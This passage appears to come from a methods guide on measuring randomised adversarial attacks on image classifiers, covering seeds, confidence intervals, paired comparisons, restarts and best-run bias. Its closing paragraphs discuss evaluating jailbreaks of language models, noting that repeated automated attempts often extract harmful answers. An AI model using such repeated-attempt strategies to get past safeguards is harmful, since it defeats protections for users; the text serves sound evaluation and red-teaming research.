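CMA-ES can give different results from the same seed even when the NumPy version is unchanged. If it uses NumPy's function for correlated Gaussian numbers, the results depend on a matrix calculation in a separate linear-algebra library. Another build of the same NumPy version may use a different library and return "completely different (but equally valid!) results".

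In 2008, NumPy's developers promised that a given seed would produce the same random numbers in every future version. Kern later argued that this promise went too far, since the results of a program's other calculations may still change. He advises anyone who needs to repeat a run exactly to use the same versions of all the software, possibly including the operating system.

Nobody outside the company that operates a commercial image service can repeat an attack run on it exactly. The company may replace its model between runs or even during one, and the service may add randomness to its answers. A tester can send the same few unmodified images at the start and end of each run to look for changes, although identical answers don't prove the model stayed the same.

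A complete log of queries and answers is more useful. Another person could then repeat the search without contacting the service, by running the attack with the same seed and taking the classifier's answers from the log. This works only as long as the code produces the same queries, because the log contains no answers for other images.

### Four levels of reproducibility

Repeating the exact numbers is only one way to check a result. *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete, 2021) describes four levels of reproducibility, which differ in whether they keep or change the artifacts (mainly code and data), the random factors (such as seeds) and the fixed factors (such as parameter settings and test problems). The last column applies this scheme to a paper about an attack.

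| Level | Artifacts | Random factors | Fixed factors | What the second study should find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Original | Original | Original | The attack fools the same images with the same query counts |
| Reproducibility | Original | New | Original | The success rate differs by no more than chance would explain |
| Replicability | New | New | Original | A program written from the paper's description supports the same conclusion |
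| Generalisability | Original or new | New | New | The conclusion also holds for other networks, perturbation limits or query budgets |

A study can treat its test images as a fixed or a random factor. Lapid and colleagues tested QuEry Attack on 200 correctly classified images picked at random. A reproducibility study should pick another 200 if it aims to draw conclusions about the whole collection of images. Reusing the same images with new seeds tests only whether the result depends on the seed.

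Replicability studies can find errors that rerunning the original code would repeat. For example, GenAttack's published crossover formula doesn't work properly with negative fitness values. Someone who implements the attack from the paper is likely to notice this, while someone who only runs the released code may not.

If a result fails to generalise, López-Ibáñez and colleagues recommend returning to the original setup in steps. For example, if an attack does badly on a new network, the tester should try it on the original network, then with the original code and finally, if possible, with the original seeds. If the published result reappears when the tester switches to the original code, a difference between the two programs probably caused the problem.

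A time limit can make even a repeatability study fail. An attack that stops after ten minutes makes more queries on an idle computer than on a busy one, so it may succeed on more images even with the same seed. Limiting the number of queries instead avoids this problem.

### When software errors matter more than seeds

A bug can change the results far more than a new seed. Andriushchenko and colleagues found one in the code for Bandits, a rival attack. The target networks expect standardised images, in which each colour channel has had an average subtracted and been divided by a standard deviation. The Bandits code skipped this step when selecting the images that the network classified correctly, so it ran the attack on the wrong set of images.

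After the correction, Bandits failed on 2.0% of the images for a version of VGG-16 under the L∞ limit, compared with the 8.4% in the original Bandits paper. The L2 results also improved:

| Network | Published: failures | Corrected: failures | Published: mean queries | Corrected: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 15.5% | 9.8% | 1,858 | 1,486 |
| ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 6.8% | 993 | 939 |
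| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 10.2% | 594 | 511 |

The fault may have made the attack look weaker, because images that a network classifies correctly even without standardisation probably get very high confidence scores and would therefore be harder to attack.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference on VGG-16 under the L∞ limit. For 1,000 images and a failure rate of 8.4%, the choice of images and the seed together would give a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, and the gap was 6.4 points. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared their own run with published figures, so other differences between the tests may have contributed. Even after the correction, Bandits failed more often than any other attack in that test.

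*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent* (2025), the kind of report that such checks produce, describes a fault that let an attack exceed its perturbation limit. The code kept each change within 8/255 but did not limit the total distance from the original image, so three changes of 8/255 in the same direction could add up to 24/255. The attack's first author, Jie Zhang, and its senior author, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged the mistake.

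A simple check could have caught this. López-Ibáñez and colleagues recommend publishing the solutions an algorithm finds, with a short program that verifies them. For an attack, the program would measure the distance between each adversarial example and its original, check that the pixel values are valid, and run the classifier on both images to get their labels. To catch the Bandits fault as well, it would have to standardise the images correctly.

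Researchers have less reason to look for faults in other people's attacks than in their own. López-Ibáñez and colleagues point out that people check their code carefully when their new method does badly, but expect a rival's method to do badly. Andriushchenko and colleagues nevertheless corrected a fault that made their own attack look better in comparison. Published corrections are rare. López-Ibáñez and colleagues found only eight among 2,484 papers in three journals on evolutionary computation and related methods.

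Some attack software doesn't run at all. Lapid and colleagues spent days, and eventually weeks, on buggy programs and broken links while looking for attacks to compare with QuEry Attack. They also found many papers that compared attacks run under different conditions, such as different norms or white-box versus black-box access. They ask researchers to publish code that others can easily run, and call for common baselines and standard ways to measure results.

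Two programs may also implement the same attack differently. By default, the first squares in torchattacks' version of Square Attack cover 80% of the image, while Andriushchenko and colleagues used 5% for their L∞ tests on ImageNet. The library also adds one more halving of the squares' area, after iteration 500. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tried starting sizes from 1.25% to 40% on ResNet-50, the attack always succeeded, but for the range as a whole they report only that the average stayed below 140 queries. At 5%, the average was about 73 queries, with a standard deviation of 2 between seeds. The starting size could therefore matter much more than the seed.

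### What to record

Another person needs the following information to repeat a run:

- **Code:** the exact version of the attack, the command that started it, and any changes to published software. The code should be in a permanent archive, because links to personal pages often stop working.
- **Random numbers:** every seed, the type of each generator, and the rule that assigns streams to images, runs and restarts.
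- **Images:** their numbers in the original collection, their order, and all cropping, resizing and standardisation. For targeted attacks, the record should include the target class of each image.
- **Classifier:** the file with the network's weights and any random defence. For a remote service, this means its name, the dates of the run, and a log of all queries and answers.
- **Attack settings:** the norm, ε, loss, query budget, number of restarts, stopping rule and all parameters of the search, including those left at their default values.
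- **Computer and software:** the GPU model, the versions of the operating system and all libraries, the numerical precision, the settings for deterministic operations, the batch size and the number of parallel workers.
- **Results for each image:** whether the attack succeeded, how many queries it used, and the final perturbed image at full precision, because rounding the pixel values could change the label. At four bytes per entry, 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels take up about 600 megabytes.

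## How many runs to make and what to report

A complete record lets someone else repeat a run, but the tester still has to decide how many seeds and images to use.

### Images and seeds are separate samples

A tester usually picks the images at random from a larger collection and the seeds from a practically endless supply, so both are random factors in the scheme of López-Ibáñez and colleagues. If the tester chose the images by hand, the result directly supports a claim about only those images.

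On the earlier test set of 200 images, the attack succeeds on 100 images with every seed, on 60 with none, and on each of the other 40 with half of all seeds, so its average success rate is 60%. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. For one run, the standard error due to the seed is 1.6 percentage points, and that due to the choice of images is 3.1 points.

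Running ten seeds instead of one takes ten times as much computing and divides the seed part of the standard error by √10, to 0.5 points. This cuts the uncertainty about these 200 images by two-thirds. The image part stays at 3.1 points because all ten runs use the same images. Since the squares of the two parts add up, the total standard error for new images falls by only a tenth, from 3.5 points to 3.1.

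### When to add seeds and when to add images

Suppose a tester attacks n images with K seeds each. For each image, let p be the probability that the attack succeeds with a random seed. Let V be the variance of p across images, and let W be the average across images of p(1 − p), the variance that the seed adds on a single image. In the example, V is 0.19 and W is 0.05.

The measured success rates of individual images differ for two reasons. The true probabilities differ, with variance V, and K runs measure each of them with an average error variance of W/K. Averaging over n images divides the sum by n:

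Var = (V + W/K)/n.

With N = nK attacks in total, this equals (KV + W)/N, which grows with K. So for a fixed number of attacks, one seed per image gives the best estimate of the success rate on new images. The table shows four ways to divide the example's 2,000 attacks between images and seeds.

| Images | Seeds per image | Standard error for new images |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.5 points |
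| 400 | 5 | 2.2 points |
| 200 | 10 | 3.1 points |

This assumes that extra images take no effort to obtain and label. If each one takes as much effort as c attacks, the best number of seeds is √(cW/V). For c = 10 this is 1.6, which means using one or two seeds. Ten seeds would be best only if each image took as much effort as 380 attacks.

Running more seeds is the better choice when the claim is about a fixed set of images, such as a standard test set, or when no more images exist. The standard error then no longer depends on V and is √(W/(nK)). In the example, it is 0.5 points with ten seeds and 0.25 with forty.

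A tester also needs more than one seed to measure how much the seed matters. Two seeds per image are enough for a first estimate of W, which is half the share of images on which the two runs disagree. In the example, the two runs disagree on about 20 of the 200 images, or 10%, so the estimate is 0.05. Running two seeds on each of a thousand images is often a sensible design, since it measures both kinds of variation and loses little precision.

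Testing on more images doesn't reduce the variation between runs if a lucky seed helps on many images at once, as with an attack that builds one perturbation for all of them. If the attack succeeds or fails on all 40 uncertain images together, the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, and a larger test set with the same mix of images would not reduce it. Averaging over ten seeds reduces the standard error to 3.2 points.

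### How DACES's developers divided seeds and images

Duwe and colleagues had to make this choice when they tuned DACES, their label-only attack. A program proposed settings, such as the population size and the initial step size, and tested each proposal on four networks. Testing every proposal with ten seeds on 200 images would have taken 10 × 4 × 200 = 8,000 attacks. (They give the figure as 800, which is the cost of the cheaper design they chose.)

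In the smaller design, each of the ten seeds had its own 20 images, so 200 images were attacked once each per network. This is a good compromise for choosing settings. If the results varied as in the 200-image example, 200 attacks would give a standard error of 3.5 points when each was on a different image, and 9.9 points when they were on 20 images with ten seeds each.

Because the design runs each image only once, it can't separate the effect of a seed from the effect of its images. If the attack does badly on one group of 20, the images may be hard or the seed unlucky. Using ten seeds instead of one doesn't change this. If luck on one image is independent of luck on the others, one seed for all 200 images would have been just as informative.

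Using the same seed for two settings doesn't make chance affect them in the same way. An attack with a population of 23 uses random numbers at a different rate from one with a population of 60, so the two searches soon have little in common.

Tuning also favours lucky settings. The program tried many proposals with only 612 queries per image and kept about one in seven for a longer test. A proposal that passes this first test is probably good but probably also lucky, so its tuning score is likely to be too optimistic. A fair estimate needs runs with new seeds, preferably on new images.

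### Intervals that allow for both kinds of luck

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. One such method, the bootstrap, imitates new experiments by drawing from the results of the old one:

1. Draw n images from the test set at random. The same image may come up several times.
2. For each image drawn, draw K results at random from its K runs, again allowing repeats.
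3. Compute the success rate.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the rates.

In the 200-image example with ten seeds, the interval runs from about 54% to 66%. Step 2 makes it slightly too wide (a standard error of 3.16 points instead of 3.12), because each image's measured success rate already includes random variation from its seeds. A tester can avoid this by skipping step 2 and keeping each image's results together.

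Skipping step 2 is safe only if the effects of chance on different images are independent. If one seed can help on many images, the tester should draw whole runs in step 2 and use the same draw for every image. With only three or five runs to draw from, the resulting interval will often be too narrow.

For a claim about the same 200 images, the images stay fixed and only the seeds vary. The standard error of 0.5 points then gives an interval from 59% to 61%. A paper should state which of the two claims its interval supports, since one interval is six times as wide as the other.

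A common mistake is to treat every pair of an image and a seed as an independent result. Ten runs on 200 images produce 2,000 results, for which the binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.1 points. The correct standard error is about three times as large if the estimate is meant to apply to new images, and about half as large if it is meant to apply only to the same 200. With a hundred seeds the formula would give 0.35 points, although the experiment would still contain only 200 images.

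The mistake can easily make two equally strong attacks look different. Suppose a tester runs each attack with ten seeds on a separate set of 200 images. If the tester uses the standard error of 1.1 points, the difference between the attacks will be significant at the usual 5% level about half the time.

### Comparing two attacks on the same images

Suppose attack A gives the results in the example. Attack B always fools the same 100 images and never fools the same 60, but fools each of the other 40 with a quarter of all seeds. Its average success rate is 55%, five percentage points below A's.

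If the tester runs attacks A and B on separate sets of 200 images, with ten seeds each, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of 4.5 points and could easily be due to chance. If both attacks run on the same 200 images, the standard error falls to 1.0 points, because a hard set of images lowers both success rates. The tester computes this standard error by subtracting B's success rate from A's on each image and treating the 200 differences as the sample. With shared images and only one seed per attack, the standard error is 2.2 points, so sharing the images helps more here than making ten times as many runs.

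Different attacks tend to struggle with the same images. For each of several label-only attacks on ResNet-50, Duwe and colleagues ranked 200 images by the size of the perturbation needed. Rank correlations between pairs of attacks ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. Zheng and colleagues also found images on which every query-based attack in their benchmark either failed or needed very many queries.

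Two attacks can share random numbers as well as images. Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking in Optimization*, recommend the same starting points for all the algorithms in a comparison, and add that common random numbers may reduce the variance further. Sharing random numbers makes sense for two versions of Square Attack that differ in one setting, which can start from the same stripes. It will do little for a genetic algorithm and CMA-ES, because they use random numbers for different things.

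When two attacks are each run once on the same images, only the images that one fools and the other doesn't help show which attack is stronger. Suppose A fools 120 images and B fools 110. If A alone fools 20 images and B alone fools 10, equally strong attacks would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time, just as 30 tosses of a fair coin would. If A instead fools every image B does and ten more, the chance is 0.2%. The success rates are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the results for each image.

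### Rank tests, effect sizes and many comparisons

Query counts need different treatment, because a few slow images can dominate an average and a failed attack has no query count. Rank tests reduce both problems by using the order of the results. To compare two attacks on many images, Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues suggest the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Each image contributes one number per attack, such as the median query count over its seeds.

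Suppose B's median query count minus A's is −30, 50, 120, 400, 900 and 8,000 on six images. The test ranks these differences by size, ignoring the signs, so −30 gets rank 1 and 8,000 gets rank 6. B needed fewer queries only on the image with rank 1, so the ranks in its favour add up to 1 out of 21. If each sign were decided by a fair coin toss, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would have a probability of about 6%. The difference of 8,000 would get rank 6 even if it were 1,000, so one slow image can't decide the outcome.

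The Mann–Whitney test compares two attacks run with many seeds on a single image. It ranks the runs of both attacks together, and failed runs can be ranked last. The Friedman test compares more than two attacks over a set of images.

Rank tests don't measure how large a difference is, and the attack that wins more often may not have the better average. Duwe and colleagues counted which of five label-only attacks found the smallest perturbation on each image after 30,000 queries. Over seven ImageNet networks with 200 images each, CGBA won 530 times and DACES 500 times. But the median perturbation size, averaged over the networks, was 3.77 for CGBA and 1.58 for DACES, because CGBA did very badly on some networks.

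Papers should therefore report the effect size (the difference itself) with an interval. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues warn that a statistically significant difference may have no practical value. They give the example of two optimisation algorithms for shortening production time on an assembly line, where the average difference between the two is too small for the line's timer to measure. For attacks, a tester could decide beforehand to count any difference below one percentage point as a draw.

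A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that two results are equal. When Duwe and colleagues compared DACES on their 200 images with DACES on 800 others, the p-values for four networks ranged from 0.24 to 0.79. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference.) The averages differed by 0.3%, which is better evidence that the larger sample changed little, though a confidence interval around that difference would be stronger evidence.

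The risk of a false finding grows with the number of comparisons. The 29 query-based attacks in BlackboxBench form 406 pairs. If all the attacks were equally good, about 20 pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. Someone who compares one new attack with the other 28 makes fewer comparisons, but also has to correct for them.

Holm's method, one of the corrections that Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues list, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With three comparisons, the thresholds are 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, in that order, and testing stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first is significant, because 0.03 is above 0.025 and testing stops before 0.04.

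### Expected running time

Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues call the expected running time the "gold standard" for combining successful and failed runs in continuous optimisation. For an attack, it equals

all queries spent ÷ number of successes.

Suppose a tester attacks one image with ten seeds and a budget of 10,000 queries. Eight runs succeed after 2,000 queries on average, and two fail. The runs use 8 × 2,000 + 2 × 10,000 = 36,000 queries in total, so the expected running time is 36,000/8 = 4,500 queries, compared with an average of 2,000 over the successful runs alone.

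The figure of 4,500 is an estimate of how many queries an attacker would need if they restarted with a new seed after every failure. There is one failure for every four successes, so the estimate is 2,000 queries for the successful run plus a quarter of the 10,000 used in a failed one.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of this number. One more failure would raise it to 6,286, and one fewer would lower it to 3,111. If no run succeeds, the estimate is undefined, and the paper can report only the number of queries made without success.

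Other fields use a penalised average, which counts each failure as a multiple of the budget. The result here is 5,600 with a factor of two and 21,600 with a factor of ten. Because the factor is arbitrary, the expected running time is easier to interpret.

The expected running time can still depend on the budget, although it is the same at every budget if the query count follows an exponential distribution. In the earlier example of an attack that can change only two entries of an image, half the runs get stuck after two queries. The expected running time is 4 queries with a budget of one, 3.5 with a budget of two and 11.5 with a budget of ten. It is highest with a budget of ten because the stuck runs make eight more queries that cannot succeed.

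The calculation should use several runs on the same image. Pooling runs on different images gives the average number of queries per success on that test set, which is also useful. But it doesn't predict the number needed for any one image, because some of the failures may come from images on which the attack can never succeed, however often it restarts.

### Curves of success against queries

A tester can plot the success rate against the number of queries without extra runs, using only the query at which each attempt first succeeded. The rate at every point is a share of all attempts, including those that failed.

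Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues distinguish two ways to read such a plot. A vertical line at 1,000 queries shows which attack succeeds more often within that budget. A horizontal line at 80% shows which attack needs fewer queries to reach that success rate. The two readings can give different answers when the curves cross. EvoBA's curve, for example, crosses its random baseline's curve at about 112 queries.

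With several seeds, the plot should show the average curve and a band around it, which the tester can get from the bootstrap by computing a whole curve for each resample. All the points on one run's curve come from the same attempts, so a lucky run can lie above the average along most of its length, and a smooth curve is not evidence that the result is stable across seeds.

A run with a budget of 10,000 queries doesn't always show how the attack would do with a budget of 1,000. Square Attack, for example, scales its schedule to the budget, so with 1,000 queries it would shrink its squares sooner. For attacks like this, a point on the curve shows what a long run had achieved after that many queries, so a tester interested in small budgets needs separate short runs.

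Label-only attacks keep shrinking their perturbations, so a useful curve for them shows the success rate against the perturbation limit at a fixed number of queries. A paper can include curves for several query budgets, such as 5,000 and 30,000.

### What benchmarking guides ask for

Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues state that one run per problem is not enough for a randomised algorithm. They recommend looking at the data first, then testing hypotheses, then asking whether the differences matter in practice. In their advice on experimental design, they set no minimum number of runs and expect researchers to work out how many their question requires. This is reasonable, but it leaves reviewers without a simple rule to enforce.

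They also discuss fixing the hypothesis and the design in advance, but warn that it is easy to run a computer experiment before registering it. For seeds, fixing the design means choosing how many to run before seeing the results. A researcher who keeps adding seeds until the new attack is ahead will eventually get a favourable average.

Several of their other recommendations apply directly to attacks. They ask for the number of evaluations, which here means queries, not just generations, since a generation may take six queries or 500. They consider it unfair to compare a tuned algorithm with an untuned one. They also want authors to report the problems their algorithm fails on.

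Zheng and colleagues test the query-based attacks in BlackboxBench on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. They measure each attack by its success rate and its mean and median number of queries, but not by how much its results vary between seeds.

They checked whether the choice of ImageNet images matters by drawing five random sets of 1,000 images. The results varied little between sets and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same, although results for single images varied widely. This supports their conclusion that 1,000 images are enough to rank attacks whose results differ clearly. The check doesn't measure the effect of the seed, because the images changed each time. If an attack's success rate is 60%, its measured rate would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points across random sets of 1,000 images, so attacks that differ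 by a point or two could still swap ranks.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark used to test 102 gradient-based attacks on nine networks. Every attack is run on the same models with the same budget, which counts both ordinary queries and gradient computations. The benchmark also keeps the best perturbation found during a run, whereas many programs return the last one.

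AttackBench plots the model's accuracy under each attack against the perturbation limit. It combines the best results of all the attacks into one curve and scores each attack by how close it comes to that curve, with 1 as the top score. An attack's score therefore depends on the other attacks tested, and a lucky run by one attack can lower the combined curve and with it the scores of the others.

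Cinà and colleagues want to remove unfair advantages such as hidden restarts and unequal budgets, but their protocol doesn't require repeated runs with new seeds. Differences between implementations were a more urgent problem. One attack, APGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Repeating the second version with new seeds would not have revealed that it was weak, because every run would have used the same code.

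### When one run is enough

Repeated runs can take a long time. On ResNet-50, DACES took an average of 17 seconds per image, and the one-parent CMA-ES attack took 276. For a single network, ten seeds on 200 images would therefore take about 9.5 hours with DACES and more than six days with the one-parent attack. A researcher who compares a dozen attacks on seven networks may have to choose between more seeds and more networks.

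One run per attack is enough if the attacks' success rates differ widely and the test set is big. If results on different images are independent, the standard deviation of a success rate over n images is at most 0.5/√n, whether the variation comes from the images, the seed or both. For the difference between two attacks, two standard deviations are at most 1.41/√n, which is 20 percentage points with 50 images, 10 points with 200 and 4.5 points with 1,000. In a single comparison, a larger gap is unlikely to be luck, and a smaller one is usually enough if both attacks are tested on the same images.

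By this rule, the genetic algorithm's lead over differential evolution in Zarzecki and Arabas's CIFAR-10 test was real, because the gap was 32 points and the limit was 16. Its 10-point lead on 20 ImageNet images was well within the limit of 32, so it may not be real.

A sensible plan for a small computing budget is to run every attack once on as many images as possible, then add seeds for every attack whose result is too close to the best one to rank. Adding seeds only for an attack that did unexpectedly badly would bias the comparison in its favour.

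The rule fails when one seed affects the whole result, as when it controls the training of a model. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares RepNoise with its own method, BECON. Both methods make language models harder to retrain for harmful purposes. With the first seed, RepNoise left 15.7% of the answers harmful and BECON left 27.5%. The order reversed with each of the other two seeds, and the averages over all three were 32.3% for RepNoise and 25.6% for BECON.

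### A model results table

The table at the end of this section gives the results of the made-up comparison of attacks A and B on the same 200 images, with ten seeds per image and a budget of 10,000 queries. A real paper would also name the network, the norm, the perturbation limit and the loss, and would plot the two success curves.

The intervals account for variation across new images and new seeds. The intervals for A and B overlap widely, but the interval for their difference is well above zero because the difference is calculated image by image. B succeeds more often within 100 queries and has a lower average query count over successful attempts, but A does better when failures are included. The median is taken over all attempts, with failures ranked after all successes.

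B succeeds at least once on only 38 of the 40 uncertain images. If its chance of success on an image is 25% per seed, it has about a 6% chance of failing on all ten seeds, so "no seeds" in the table doesn't mean success is impossible.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (95% interval) | 60.0% (53.9 to 66.1) | 55.0% (48.6 to 61.4) | 5.0 points (3.1 to 6.9) |
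| Standard deviation between single runs | 1.6 points | 1.4 points | – |
| Lowest and highest success rate of the ten runs | 57.5%, 62.5% | 53.0%, 57.0% | – |
| Images fooled with all, some and no seeds | 100, 40, 60 | 100, 38, 62 | – |
| Success within 100 queries | 31% | 35% | −4 points |
| Success within 1,000 queries | 48% | 47% | 1 point |
| Mean queries, successes only | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| Median queries, all attempts | 1,240 | 2,300 | −1,060 |
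| All queries spent, per success | 7,567 | 8,782 | −1,215 |

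## Average run, best run and repeated attempts

A paper with ten runs of an attack could call at least three different numbers its success rate. For attacks A and B in the results table above, they are:

| Success rate | Attack A | Attack B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average run | 60.0% | 55.0% | Which attack does better with one attempt per image? |
| Best of ten runs | 62.5% | 57.0% | Almost none |
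| Images fooled in at least one of five attempts | 69.4% | 65.3% | How much can a persistent attacker achieve? |

Comparing one attack's success rate from a single attempt with another's from repeated attempts can reverse their ranking. Attack A is stronger, but B succeeds on more images with five attempts than A does with one. Three attempts would be enough to put B ahead, at 61.6%.

### Success in at least one of k attempts

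If an attack fools an image with probability p per seed, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.5 and five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 1/32, or 96.9%. Attack A should therefore succeed on an average of 38.75 of its 40 uncertain images, plus the 100 on which it always succeeds. Its success rate rises from 60% to 69.4%, and the classifier's robust accuracy falls from 40% to 30.6%, assuming it classified all 200 images correctly before the attack. Further attempts add almost nothing, because few uncertain images remain and A never succeeds on the other 60.

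Five attempts can use up to five times the query budget of one. An attacker who stops at the first success makes 2.4 attempts per image on average, and 86% of the attempts after the first are on the 60 images on which the attack never succeeds.

The gain from repetition depends on how the success probabilities are spread over the images. The three test sets compared earlier all have an average success rate of 60%, but five attempts separate them:

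| Success probabilities of the 200 images | One attempt | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 120 at p = 1, 80 at p = 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 at p = 1, 40 at p = 0.5, 60 at p = 0 | 60% | 69.4% |
| All 200 at p = 0.6 | 60% | 99.0% |

Results from real attacks can differ greatly from the bottom row. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained digit classifier with PGD under an L2 limit of 2. Robust accuracy was 79.6% with one random start, 67.4% with ten and 59.8% with a hundred. If each start had the same chance of about 20% of succeeding on every image, ten starts would have reduced robust accuracy to about 10%.

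The formula requires independent attempts, but those of the white-box attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) are dependent by design. Once the attack has found an adversarial example, it restarts from a random point half as far from the original image as the closest adversarial example so far. For such attacks, a tester has to run the whole series and count the successes.

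Repetition can also produce false successes if the classifier is random. If a classifier mislabels an unmodified image 5% of the time, twenty queries have a 64% chance of producing at least one wrong label. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) avoids this by using the same set of random noise vectors throughout a series of attacks on an image.

### Several short runs or one long run

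More attempts help if each one gets a full budget. To find out whether restarting is worthwhile, a tester must compare options with the same total number of queries, such as five runs of 2,000 and one run of 10,000. Which does better depends on the hazard rate, the chance that the next query succeeds if none has so far. The table shows three made-up cases.

| Queries needed for success | One run of 10,000 | Five runs of 2,000 |
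|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 5,000 | 86% | 86% |
| Half the runs get stuck for good, the rest are exponential with mean 500 | 50% | 97% |
| At least 3,000, plus an exponential with mean 3,000 | 90% | 0% |

If the time to success is exponentially distributed, the hazard rate (the rate at which unfinished runs succeed) is constant, so restarting makes no difference. If some runs get stuck, they make up a growing share of the unfinished runs, so the hazard rate falls over time and restarting helps. If a search needs long preparation before it can succeed, restarting discards that work.

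*Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that restarting a local search at a suitable time lowers its average runtime if the runtime is long-tailed. A runtime is long-tailed if a run that has already lasted very long will almost certainly last a good while longer. Evolutionary algorithms can behave similarly. In *Grammatical Evolution with Restarts for Fast Fractal Generation* (2008), bad choices early in a run sometimes led the evolutionary algorithm to a dead end, and several restart strategies made it faster.

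*Initial Design Strategies and their Effects on Sequential Model-Based Optimization* (2020) gives a simple way to compare one long run with several shorter ones. If one long run succeeds half the time, two runs of half the length are more likely to produce at least one success when each succeeds more than 1 − √(1/2), or 29%, of the time. For four runs of a quarter of the length, the threshold is 16%. On one test function, four runs of 128 evaluations did better than one run of 512.

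*A Generic Bet-and-run Strategy for Speeding Up Traveling Salesperson* (2016) tests a compromise that makes several short runs and continues only the best one. With a small time budget on one route-planning problem, four to ten short runs worked best. A score-based attack could do the same by trying five starts for 200 queries each and continuing the one with the lowest margin. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) uses another compromise, which gives the first run a fixed share of the time and each later run the same share of what remains. With a share of one half, the runs get a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the total time. This slows the search at first but makes eventual success more reliable.

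A restart can also use a larger population, in case the old one was too small. *Optimal Restart Strategies for Parameter-dependent Optimization Algorithms* (2025) measures how many queries this wastes compared with choosing the right size from the start. Suppose an attack needs a population of at least 150 candidates and runs for the same number of generations after each restart. Starting with 150 would take 150 queries per generation. Starting with 50 and doubling gives populations of 50, 100 and 200, for a total of 350 queries per generation across the three runs. Adding ten candidates at a time instead brings the total to 1,100, and multiplying by ten brings it to 550.

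Published results rarely separate the effect of restarting from that of a larger budget. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), lengthening a PGD attack to 100 steps lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. With 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, accuracy fell to 52.9%. But the restarts used 1,000 times as many steps as the single 100-step run, and the test covered only 1,000 images, so the choice of images alone gives a standard error of 1.6 points.

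### Picking the best seed

The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average. The standard deviation between runs of attack A is 1.6 points, so reporting the best of ten seeds adds about 2.4 points, and reporting the best of a hundred adds about 4. A researcher who compares a new attack's best run with one run of a rival could report a lead of about 2.4 points even if the two attacks were identical.

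An attacker who makes ten runs can keep the successes from all of them. For attack A, that covers 70% of the images, compared with 62.5% for the best single run, so the best run also understates what an attacker can do.

Reporting the best run is reasonable for an attack that builds one perturbation for many images, because an attacker can make ten universal patches, test them and use the best one. That patch's success rate should then be measured on new images, because its rate on the images used to choose it is biased upward.

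Le and Cao make a similar argument about networks trained with different seeds. They regard picking the seed with the highest certified robustness as tuning after the test, and warn that its advantage may disappear on other images. Some of that advantage can be real, because a trained network keeps the same weights when it is given new images. An attack that searches separately on each image keeps nothing from earlier searches, so a lucky seed gives it no advantage on new images.

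Tuning on the test images causes the same problem. If a researcher tries 20 equally good settings of attack A, running each once on the same 200 images, the top-scoring one will look about 3 points better than it is. As with the tuning of DACES, a fair estimate needs new seeds and preferably new images.

### Testing a defence and comparing attacks

When testing a defence, by contrast, it's fine to try many seeds and to tune the attack on the test images. An adversarial example counts however the tester found it, because anyone can check its label and its distance from the original. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness a "negative goal", since a defender has to show that no attack works. It advises testers to imagine an attacker who will spend whatever time is necessary, and notes that at least ten random starting points have proved effective.

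A persistent attacker's success rate should appear next to the rate per attempt, because either figure alone would be misleading. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both for automated attempts to get harmful answers from an AI model. In several areas, including cyberattacks and influence operations, individual attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search succeeded in most of the scenarios.

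A comparison of attacks is unfair if only one method gets repeated attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined such a case among jailbreaks, which are methods of making a language model comply with harmful requests. A published comparison reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for its rival, but the first method was allowed 392 answers per request and the second only one. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

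Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2, an older language model, 50 times each. At a setting that makes answers very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. A sophisticated attack with 50 attempts should have to beat this baseline. The equivalent baseline for image attacks is random noise with the same number of queries.

Giving each method the same number of attempts may not make a comparison fair. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that some attempts can take more computation than others, for example because one method also calculates gradients. Restarts may also be hidden in the software. Cinà and colleagues list the number of restarts among the details that often make two versions of the same attack perform differently.

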